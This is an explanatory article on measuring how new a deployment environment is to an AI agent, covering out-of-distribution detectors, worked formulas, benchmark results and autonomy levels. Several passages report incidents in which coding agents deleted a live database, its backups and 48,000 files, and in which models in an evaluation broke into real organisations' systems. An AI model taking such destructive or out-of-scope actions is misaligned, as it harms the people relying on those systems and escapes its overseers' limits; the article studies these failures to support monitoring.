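# Measuring how new a deployment environment is to an AI agent, and whether the measure can set its autonomy

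## What makes an environment new to an agent

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by acting on its environment and observing the results. Developers train and test an agent in environments they control, but customers use it in other environments, where an agent that did well in testing can fail. Environmental novelty is how much the environment where an agent is used differs from those where it was trained and tested. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and safety engineering have proposed many ways to measure it, partly to predict failures and partly to decide how much an agent may do without a person's approval.

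A terminal agent is a language model that works by issuing text commands to a computer and reading the output. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for systems whose progress depends on this exchange, so a chatbot that occasionally runs a command does not qualify. Tests usually run in a container, an isolated, disposable software environment with a few files in it. Terminal-Bench, the standard benchmark, has 89 tasks. Each consists of a written instruction, a container, automatic checks and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

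Now a company installs the agent on its own servers. The agent's deployment environment is those servers and everything else it acts on and receives responses from in real use. The requests will differ because employees ask for things that no benchmark includes. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that benchmark tasks often diverge from developers' real workflows, so a high score may be little evidence of how well an agent does routine work. The tools will differ too, such as an older database client or a deployment script that exists nowhere else. The responses will also differ, since a query that took a second in the container may time out on a table with a billion rows.

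Permissions can matter more than any of these, because they can give a deployed agent access to a live database, which a benchmark container doesn't have. In April 2026 a coding agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment (the rehearsal copy) of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. The founder explained in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that access tokens with broad permissions had let the agent reach from one environment into another.

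### The agent's loop and how it can change

An agent runs in a loop. It receives an observation and chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the next observation shows part of that state. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines a terminal task as $(I, E, G)$: the instruction, the environment, and a grader that returns 1 for success. The environment's dynamics, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, are the probabilities of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and the action $a$. A server's state includes every file, process and setting on it, but the agent observes only a few lines of text.

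Change in an environment is measured against a reference set, which is the recorded inputs, episodes or scenarios that represent what the agent already knows. Distribution shift means that situations occur with different probabilities in deployment than in the reference set. A case is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the reference set.

The usual terms for how environments differ come from classification, where $x$ is an input and $y$ the correct answer. In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then given cartoons, which look different but have the same correct labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines concept shift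 as a change in $p(y \mid x)$ while $p(x)$ stays the same, so the same input can have a different correct answer. For example, "Clean up the old logs" may mean deleting them at one company and archiving them for seven years at another that has a legal duty to keep records. The paper also lists label shift, in which the mix of answers $p(y)$ changes but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before.

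*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest shift for any learning system, since no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. Concept shift also makes novelty harder to measure, because a detector that looks only at requests will miss the shift if the requests themselves haven't changed.

Unlike a classifier of single images, an agent can also encounter changed dynamics. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis et al., 2024) separates sensory anomalies, which change the observations but not the dynamics, from semantic anomalies, which change the dynamics, $P(s' \mid s, a)$. Hodge and colleagues' examples for a driving agent are a switch from day to night, which changes what the cameras record, and a change in tyre friction, which changes the effect of braking. Hodge and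 colleagues use "semantic" for changed labels as well as changed dynamics. For terminal agents, Singh and colleagues divide changes more finely, into changes in what the agent observes, how it can act, what the environment permits, and how the environment responds.

### Novelty depends on the agent and the task

None of this yet settles whether a given server is new. A read-only folder is a serious obstacle for an agent that planned to write its results there but doesn't affect one that writes elsewhere. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest attempt to define novelty. It starts from the world's state $w$, which the agent can never access directly. A perceptual operator (sensors plus any processing outside the agent) turns $w$ into an observation $x$. The experience $E$ is the record of all world states the agent has been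 through, whether or not it remembers them.

Two functions then measure dissimilarity, $D_w$ between world states and $D_o$ between the observations they give rise to. Both depend on the task, so two states that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task can have a dissimilarity of zero. A new state $w'$ is a world novelty if

$$\min_{w \in E} D_w(w, w') > \delta_w,$$

that is, if even the most similar state in the agent's experience lies further away than a threshold $\delta_w$. Observation novelty has the same form, with $D_o$ and $\delta_o$. Agent novelty has no distance in it: it occurs when the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or matches it to a special state reserved for novel inputs. An agent that confidently files a new situation under the wrong familiar heading therefore registers no agent novelty at all.

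Novelty can occur in the world, the observations or the agent's response without occurring in all three, and Boult and colleagues name the combinations. An imperceptible novelty is a change in the world that produces no new observations. An ignored novelty is one that the agent fails to register. A faux novelty is an observation that is new, or that the agent treats as new, when nothing relevant in the world has changed. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes what amounts to a steady source of faux novelties. When an underwater vehicle's control software moves from a clean simulator to the open sea, sensor noise makes it report discrepancies constantly, and the vehicle may replan in a loop, freeze and drift off course.

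Boult and colleagues applied their theory to CartPole, a standard toy problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The world state includes gravity, the length of the pole, the strength of the push and any sideways force on the cart. The agent observes only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. To measure dissimilarity, they set two worlds to the same observed state, applied the same action in both, and averaged the squared difference between the resulting observations over a run. This is the prediction error of an agent that is optimal for the old world and has moved to the new one.

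They then changed the strength of the push. The prediction error grew with the size of the change, but the agent kept the pole up just as well, except when the push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it knocked the pole over at once. Changes in gravity and pole length were similarly harmless. A steady sideways force also raised the prediction error, but performance fell because the force changes whether left or right is the correct choice. A different push strength makes the agent's forecasts wrong without affecting which choice is correct.

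A high novelty score can accompany no loss or a large one. The cases differ in regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. Evaluators can determine regret only after the fact, which is a problem for setting an agent's autonomy in advance. They can measure novelty before any damage occurs, but novelty alone is the wrong basis for that decision.

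Harmful changes can also look familiar. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, the agent must count the log lines that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The altered version stores the same logs in a different text encoding, UTF-16, which puts an extra zero byte between the letters. An ordinary search then returns a count of zero, with no error message. Zero errors is normal for a healthy server, and in one run the agent reported it. In another run, the agent questioned the zeros, inspected the raw bytes, found the encoding and got the counts right. Both agents could have found the evidence, but what an agent observes depends partly on where it chooses to look. A novelty score based only on the command output from the first run would have had very little evidence of the change.

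*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) defines novelty by the change to the environment alone, without reference to the agent. It argues that agents with different histories never face the "same" novelty in Boult's sense, so they can't be compared. That objection is fair when the goal is to compare agents. But a company deciding what one particular agent may do on its servers needs a definition that takes that agent into account, and the paper acknowledges that agent-relative definitions help to show how prepared an agent is.

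### Inside the permitted domain and still new

A robotaxi may drive only within its operational design domain (ODD), the written set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds and amounts of rain. Hodge and colleagues use four nested regions to show why conditions within the ODD are not always familiar to the system.

The outermost, $W$, is the world, everything that the system could meet. $C$, the ODD, lies within $W$. $M$ is the part of $C$ that the trained model adequately covers. $M$ has holes, $B$, where the model errs because of its structure or training. The example given is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside $C$. A rare European sign, present in only a few training images, lies in $C$ but outside $M$. A sign that the model never learned, because the developers had tuned its training for the best overall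 score, falls in $B$.

Suppose a robotaxi moves to a city with the same speed limits and weather as its old one, but where trams stop in mid-street and passengers step down into the traffic lane. If its operational design domain (ODD) is "urban streets, daylight, up to 50 km/h", every condition still holds, but the model may never have encountered such a scene.

The regions need different detection methods. A simple rule can detect a departure from $C$, provided that the car can sense the relevant condition. Novelty scores are meant for the band between $C$ and $M$. Region $B$ is much harder because its inputs may closely resemble the training data, and a measure of distance from those data will then be low where the model errs. Hodge and colleagues suggest that a "wrapper", a separate algorithm around the model, can be tailored to flag such inputs. This division into regions fits a language-model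 agent only loosely, because its training text covers a great deal outside any company's ODD and its developers cannot simply list what $M$ contains.

### Before deployment and during it

A company can measure novelty before it deploys the agent. It collects a sample from the new environment (a month of support tickets, the command logs, the versions of installed tools) and compares it with the reference set to get one figure for the whole environment. The company then has time to gather more training data or call off the deployment. A monitor that runs during deployment instead scores each input or step as it arrives, and its alarm has to hand control to a person or trigger a safe fallback early enough to help.

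Measuring how new an environment is before deployment depends on an accurate description of that environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the machines online, and neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner had noticed. Models broke into the systems of three real organisations, mostly treating them as part of the exercise. No comparison based on the written specification would have flagged the difference, because the specification was wrong. Anthropic lists real-time log monitoring among the measures that would have exposed the problem sooner.

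### Reading a detector's results

A detector usually produces a novelty score, a number that rises as an input, episode or environment differs more from the reference set. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random new case above a random familiar one. Suppose four familiar cases score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and three new ones score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The new case scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, all except 0.5 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

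Acting on the score requires a threshold. A threshold of 0.45 flags all three new cases and one of the four familiar ones, for a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarm but misses one of the new cases. Hodge and colleagues therefore advise developers to specify a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate (the share of new cases caught) and to avoid requirements such as "a robust OOD detector".

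A detector with a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when novelty is rare. If an agent runs 10,000 commands a day, ten of them in new conditions, and the detector catches 90% of new cases with a false-positive rate of 5%, the operator gets nine true alarms a day and about 500 false ones.

The speed of detection also matters, so *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) scores its detectors on the delay between a change and the alarm, among other measures. In September 2026 a developer reported that a coding agent had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. A correct alarm two minutes into that job would have come after the deletion had finished. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding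 a test environment and treated Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere, as ordinary folders, so it followed them into the live files.

Calibration, a separate property, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent gives each of 100 commands a 90% chance of success and 90 succeed, it is calibrated on those commands. If 70 succeed, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. AUROC can't detect this overconfidence because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score in the example above changes 0.9 to 0.81 but leaves the order, and therefore the AUROC, the same. An agent that is well calibrated on the reference set may still be poorly calibrated on a new server.

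### How much the agent may do alone

A novelty score would control an agent's autonomy level, which is how much the agent may do before a person must approve, help or take over. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. The right-hand column below applies them to an agent that upgrades software on a company's servers.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | On the servers |
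|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | An engineer runs the upgrade and asks for the next command |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The engineer migrates the database while the agent updates scripts |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | The agent drafts a plan and asks which service to upgrade first |
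| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles, credentials and consequential actions | The agent stops for a signature before it deletes data |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch | The engineer reads the log the next morning |

These are not the levels familiar from self-driving cars, which run from 0, no automation, to 5, full automation with unlimited operational scope.

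Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can run at level 2 if its developers make it consult the user often, and a weak one at level 5 if its task is simple and well scoped. They propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and operational environment. A change to either could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to reapply, with a quicker procedure for minor changes. Deciding whether a move to new servers or a new city is minor requires some measure of how much the new environment differs from the old one.

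## Scoring single inputs with out-of-distribution detectors

Many out-of-distribution detectors score one input at a time, such as a camera image from a robotaxi or a request to a language model. Most of the research is on trained image classifiers. The usual detectors are "post-hoc", meaning they use numbers the classifier already computes, so a company with access to those numbers can add a detector without retraining the model.

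A classifier first turns an image $x$ into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, the features $z$. It then combines the features into one number per class, the logit $\ell_c$, and outputs the class with the largest logit. A detector can compute its score from the logits, from the features, or from a model of familiar inputs that is separate from the classifier.

The threshold usually comes from familiar data alone. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure, which is to score familiar inputs kept out of training and set the threshold so that 95% of them pass. This fixes false alarms at 5% of familiar inputs but does not determine how many new inputs also pass. Many papers report the share of new inputs that pass as "FPR95", the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. "Positive" here means a familiar input, though an alarm operator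 would expect it to mean a new one.

### Five scores and how to calculate them

The formulas below all give higher scores to newer inputs. Published versions often have the opposite sign.

The simplest score comes from the maximum softmax probability. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is 1 minus the largest of them:

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = 1 - \max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

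The energy score uses the same logits but keeps their overall size:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}$$

Suppose one image has logits of 6, 2 and 1, and another has 2, −2 and −3. The gaps between the logits are the same, so both images get a largest probability of 0.976 and the same softmax score. Their energy scores are −6.02 and −2.02. The second image is newer by the energy score because its logit for every class is lower.

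Mahalanobis distance uses the features. Developers calculate the average features $\mu_c$ of each class in the reference set, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of the normal variation:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

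If a single class is centred on (0, 0) and has two unrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 10, the point (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3²/1² = 9, and the point (0, 10) has one of 10²/10² = 1. The second point is more than three times as far from the centre in ordinary distance, but a deviation of 10 is normal for a feature that varies so much. Correcting for this variation can make a large difference. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of distance to separate 10,000 harmless texts from 2,000 toxic ones. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944, and ordinary distance had 0.733.

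Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It is the distance from the input's features to the $k$-th closest example in the reference set, $z_{(k)}$:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

A nearest-neighbour detector has to store and search its reference set. It also suffers from "hubness", which *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) describes as a problem of high-dimensional spaces. A few reference examples become the nearest neighbours of disproportionately many other points, so new inputs can appear close to familiar ones.

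A density model needs neither a classifier nor labels. Developers train a generative model to estimate $p(x)$, the probability density of familiar inputs, and use the negative log-likelihood as the score:

$$s_{\text{density}}(x) = -\log p(x)$$

### Unusual features, uncertain labels and origin

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common scores do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature scores measure whether the input's features are unusual for the classifier, and logit scores measure whether the classifier is uncertain which of its known labels applies. Either score can be wrong about where the input came from, because training only rewards a classifier for telling its own classes apart.

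They demonstrated this with a small network they had trained to 95% accuracy on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues tested whether a better distance measure could separate familiar images from OOD ones. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and built what they call an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and OOD images. A real detector never has OOD images to train on. On the more difficult OOD sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible for any feature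 score. That is slightly too strong, since a detector with a curved boundary might do better than a linear one, but the oracle failed on some images despite its large advantage.

Irrelevant features were a second source of error. Mahalanobis distance counts every direction in the feature space, although familiar and new images may differ in only a few of them. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for a given OOD set, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed OOD images to choose the directions, and the 32 directions that helped to detect one OOD set made two others harder to detect.

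Logit scores misjudge both familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier can reasonably be uncertain about them even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues used logit scores to separate these photographs from OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Classifiers also labelled pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as confidently as familiar photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the logit scores also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images, averaged over 14 networks.

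The odds that an input comes from elsewhere depend on the ratio $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{familiar}}(x)$. Density models look more principled because they estimate $p(x)$ directly, but they supply only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, one for familiar values, centred on 0, and one for new values, centred on 2. A correct model of the familiar values scores each value by its distance from 0, so it flags −2 as readily as 2, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives higher values higher scores and has an AUROC of about 0.92, the best possible.

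The same thing happened with real image features. Li and colleagues deliberately worsened the statistical model behind Mahalanobis distance by moving its covariance matrix towards one that treats all features alike, and detection steadily improved. Ganguly and colleagues found the reverse with toxic text. The two-feature example above shows how both results can occur. Mahalanobis distance is the better score if new inputs differ along the first feature, and ordinary distance is better if they differ only along the second, but nobody knows how the inputs will differ before they arrive.

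### Larger models, ensembles and examples of novelty

Larger models learn more features, some of which happen to distinguish new inputs from familiar ones, so detection improves with model size, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models of increasing size. The largest, pre-trained on images from across the internet, still had an estimated irreducible error of over 5% when the OOD images resembled ImageNet photographs. The best of six standard scores consistently did worse than the oracle.

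Disagreement among an ensemble of separately trained networks can serve as a novelty score. It reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine which model is right. Adding familiar training data reduces this uncertainty, even though new inputs remain just as new. With unlimited familiar data, the uncertainty would vanish and the score could no longer detect new inputs. Li and colleagues saw the start of this decline in a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that represented its epistemic uncertainty explicitly. It got worse at detecting new inputs as they gave it more training data.

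Outlier exposure adds examples of unfamiliar inputs to the training data and trains the classifier to be uncertain about them. In Li and colleagues' test, it improved detection of most of the unseen classes, but not of handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the outliers in training. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes with altered appearance, which the classifier should still have recognized.

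Adding an "anything else" class has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Benchmarks can hide how badly such training transfers, because developers often fit a detector on half of an OOD dataset and test it on the other half. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) compared this with fitting the detector on some OOD datasets and testing it on a different one. They fitted a linear detector to all the features of a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The AUROC was 0.945 under the usual procedure but 0.747 on an unseen dataset, because the detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. A score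 that used no OOD data reached 0.808.

On ImageNet the drop was smaller, from 0.989 to 0.917, and the fitted detector still beat the unfitted score, which reached 0.891. Lee and Kang found that fitting was safe when they used a designated validation set to choose only a single constant in the formula. A robotaxi company that fits a detector on images of fog and snow therefore needs to test it separately on other kinds of novelty, because a high score on more fog is poor evidence that the detector will flag a tram stop in the middle of the street.

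### What recent detectors achieve

These objections do not make detectors useless. On most image benchmarks they do much better than guessing, and some of the newer ones fail less often. Yang and colleagues designed CORE (Confidence and Orthogonal Residual) around information that the classifier leaves unused. To calculate the logit of the predicted class, a classifier uses only the part of $z$ that points along that class's weight vector $w$. CORE separates the two parts:

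$$z_{\parallel} = \frac{z^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w, \qquad z_{\perp} = z - z_{\parallel}$$

The residual $z_{\perp}$ doesn't affect the logit of the predicted class. Yang and colleagues found that the residuals of familiar images in a class tend to point in a shared direction, unlike those of OOD images. Suppose the weight vector for "cat" is (1, 0, 0) and the residuals of familiar cats point along (0, 1, 0). An image with features (5, 2, 0) and one with (5, 0, 2) both get a logit of 5 for "cat". CORE measures how well each residual matches the class's usual direction by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the first image and 0 for the second. It then rescales the cosine and the energy score to a common range and adds them.

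The table gives AUROCs from their comparison of 17 scores in five combinations of network and training data. ResNet-18 is a small convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ViT, ImageNet | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.792 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.745 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.815 | 0.448 | 0.727 |
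| CORE | 0.821 | 0.843 | 0.849 |

CORE had the highest average score and came first in three of the five settings. Its lowest score was 0.808, while nearest-neighbour distance did worse than random guessing on the vision transformer. This was partly because the ImageNet tests used only about 1% of the training images as the reference set. With all of them, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.778.

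CORE is only modestly better than older methods. An improved version of Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.836. CORE's false-positive rate at 95% true positives still averaged 59%, which is too high for a detector that has to work alone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE weakens when new classes closely resemble familiar ones. It can catch some confident mistakes because it recovers information that the classifier's last layer discards, but it cannot detect a difference that the network never represented in its features, as happened with the dogs.

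Which detector works best also depends on how developers trained the classifier. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of a network that shared an architecture and ImageNet data but differed in training method. No detector was best on every version. The pairing of detector and model explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either the detector or the model alone. Detection also declined slightly once a model's accuracy exceeded the standard version's 76%. A company that replaces its model with a more accurate one should therefore test the detector again.

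### Detecting errors instead of origins

A robotaxi that recognises pedestrians as well at dusk as at noon has no use for an alarm at dusk. Zhu and Zhang (2025) argue in *TrustLoRA* that a reliable model should accept the shifted inputs it recognises correctly and reject those it gets wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues make the related point that developers design networks to give the same answer despite changes in lighting, position or style, so using those answers to detect such changes works against the design.

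How well a detector identifies errors can differ considerably from how well it identifies an input's origin. Krumpl and colleagues measured both for three detectors, and the average AUROCs are below. The GRAM detector uses statistics of the network's activations from its early to its late layers.

| Detector | New images vs familiar images classified correctly | New images vs familiar images classified wrongly | Correct vs wrong answers on familiar images |
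|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

GRAM is the most consistent of the three at detecting new inputs, since it separates them from familiar images equally well whether or not the classifier was right about the familiar image. But its score contains almost no information about errors. If a company used it to decide when a model may act alone, the model's mistakes on familiar inputs would pass as easily as its correct answers. Softmax probability is much better at catching those mistakes but worse at separating them from new inputs. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports the same conflict in models that combine several kinds of input, where methods optimised for OOD detection generally do less well at detecting failures.

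It can still help to measure whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. If an input belongs to none of the classes a model knows, every answer is wrong, but the model labels many such inputs confidently, so softmax probability misses them. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two scores with separate thresholds. The system accepts an answer only if the input looks familiar and the answer looks likely to be correct.

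The F1 score used here balances how many accepted answers are correct against how many familiar inputs the system accepts and gets right. On CIFAR-100, with out-of-distribution (OOD) images similar to the familiar ones, softmax alone scored 67.4 out of 100, and adding the best OOD score raised this to 67.7. With very different images, the improvement was larger, from 57.0 to 59.2. Adding an OOD score therefore helps less when new inputs are harder to recognise.

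Thresholds are also a weakness. In another test, Li, Sha and colleagues chose both thresholds using one kind of OOD image, then tested on handwritten digits. The F1 score was 26.0, compared with 31.9 when they chose the thresholds using the digits. Two scores still beat either alone, but much of the possible benefit depended on knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

### Inputs to language models

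It is hard even to say which inputs are familiar to a large language model. Developers rarely disclose the training data, and it is so broad that testers struggle to find text that is certainly new. Hofmann and colleagues add that training has several phases with different data, so it is unclear which phase should define the familiar distribution. For example, a request might count as familiar if something like it was on a web page in the training data, or only if the model was trained to answer similar requests.

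One could count how many of a text's short word sequences occur in the training data. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) uses such a count to check whether test questions have leaked into training, and points out that it requires the training data itself. Perplexity requires only the model's output probabilities. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $u_1, \dots, u_N$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(u) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

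where $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, whatever the length of the text. The plain likelihood of the same text halves with each token, so a long text looks rarer than a short one even if every word is predictable.

Averaging solves that problem but can hide a single very unlikely token. If all 100 tokens in a script have a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Lowering the probability of one token to 0.0001 raises the perplexity to 2.18. For a terminal agent, that token could be the name of the folder to delete.

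There is some evidence that perplexity tracks familiarity. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that the perplexity of statements for OLMo, a family of models with public training data, correlated strongly with how often the statements' word sequences occurred in that data. They then rewrote true and false statements with typos, in odd word order or in another language, and tested whether a simple classifier could tell true from false using a model's internal activations. For one Llama model, the AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original statements and fell as perplexity rose. It also fell for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so high perplexity can be a sign of fragile knowledge.

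Low perplexity is much less reassuring, because perplexity also depends on style. In *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025), texts written by people had an average perplexity of 43.0, while versions rephrased by a LLaMA model averaged 18.4. A request that an employee has polished with a chatbot may therefore look more familiar than the original. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) describes models that give minimal answers when the user forbids commas or the word "the". The underlying models assigned full answers without commas about the same likelihood as ordinary text, so their likelihood would not have predicted the failure.

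Hofmann and colleagues tested several scores on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. Other researchers had found that such a model, when given CNN articles, often produced "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. A detector would ideally flag those articles, but the perplexity of the model's summaries had an AUROC of 0.417 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, worse than guessing. On average, the model was more confident in its summaries of the unfamiliar articles than in those of BBC articles.

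Feature scores did better. A language model produces a list of features for every token, and the usual approach loses information by averaging these lists before measuring the distance. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every new text has two with (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to (0, 0), so no distance between the averages can separate them. Hofmann and colleagues' detector, AP-OOD, instead learns how much weight to give each token. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, its AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.690 for Mahalanobis distance.

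Even Mahalanobis distance flagged Reddit posts and summaries of casual conversations as OOD almost perfectly, because they look nothing like news. Detection was much harder in English-to-French translation, where AP-OOD's best average was 0.774 and the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts also accepted about 70% of the OOD ones. The models in these tests are small, including one with 160 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the models that run agents.

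Ganguly and colleagues choose their own reference set, so they don't need to know what was in the training data. Their detector, T3, compares each prompt with about 40,000 harmless ones. Three models turn the prompts into features, and T3 calculates where the new prompt lies relative to its nearest neighbours in each feature space. It then scores how unusual those results would be for a harmless prompt. T3 needs no examples of harmful text. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the posts in one offensive set, T3 wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

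That gap probably overstates how well T3 detects harm. The harmless prompts are instructions to an assistant, and the offensive examples are social-media posts, so a detector can separate many of them by the kind of text. Ganguly and colleagues also report good results on code and workplace requests, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

A company could apply the same method to a terminal agent, with requests and command output from successful past sessions as the reference set. This would define "familiar" clearly without requiring the model's training data. The company would still have to choose the model that computes the features, and the evidence conflicts on whether that model should be fine-tuned. Ganguly and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning a model for a particular task broke up the clusters that make new text easy to detect. The survey *Reliable and Responsible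 Foundation Models* (2026) reports a study of LLaMA models in which fine-tuning on familiar data could improve detection. The company would have to test both the original and the fine-tuned model on its own data.

A careful choice of reference set cannot help when the text is the same in both environments, as with the request to clean up old logs. The same restart command that is harmless on a test machine may interrupt thousands of customers on a live server. To detect such differences, a monitor has to follow what happens after the agent acts, often over a whole episode.

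## Detecting changes in how the environment responds

Suppose a terminal agent deletes a temporary folder on a test machine. The command prints nothing and affects only that folder. On a company's server, the same command also prints nothing, but a synchronisation service copies the deletion to forty laptops. An input detector cannot flag the difference, because only the dynamics, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, differ.

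An agent's actions also affect what it observes next, unlike an image classifier's answers. A robotaxi that brakes too late on a wet road ends up closer to the car in front, which changes its next camera images. A small change in dynamics can therefore lead an agent, step by step, into situations that its training never covered.

Most research on detecting changed dynamics uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The environments are usually games or simulated robots. Their states are short lists of numbers, and researchers can change the physics at a known moment.

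### From a prediction to an alarm

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* describes the basic procedure. Developers record normal runs and train a transition model to predict the next observation from earlier ones. During deployment, a monitor predicts each observation before it arrives and uses the prediction error as the novelty score. Later transition models also take the agent's action as an input, because braking and accelerating from the same state lead to different next states.

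One common version is PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model). It consists of several networks, each trained on a different sample of the normal data. Each network outputs a range of possible next states with their probabilities, and the monitor draws several guesses from each. The score is the squared distance between the real next state and the closest guess:

$$\text{error}_t = \min_{m,k} \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

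where $\hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1}$ is guess $k$ from network $m$. Suppose a spacecraft fires its engine and the guesses for its vertical speed are −1.1, −1.0 and −0.8 metres per second. If the real speed is −0.9, the closest guess is off by 0.1 and the score is 0.01. If the engine has lost power and the real speed is −1.6, the score is 0.25. Taking the closest guess prevents ordinary randomness from counting as novelty, as long as the guesses cover it.

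Ensemble disagreement uses only the differences between the networks' predictions. It is their average squared distance from their mean, $\bar{s}_{t+1}$:

$$\text{disagreement}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat{s}^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar{s}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

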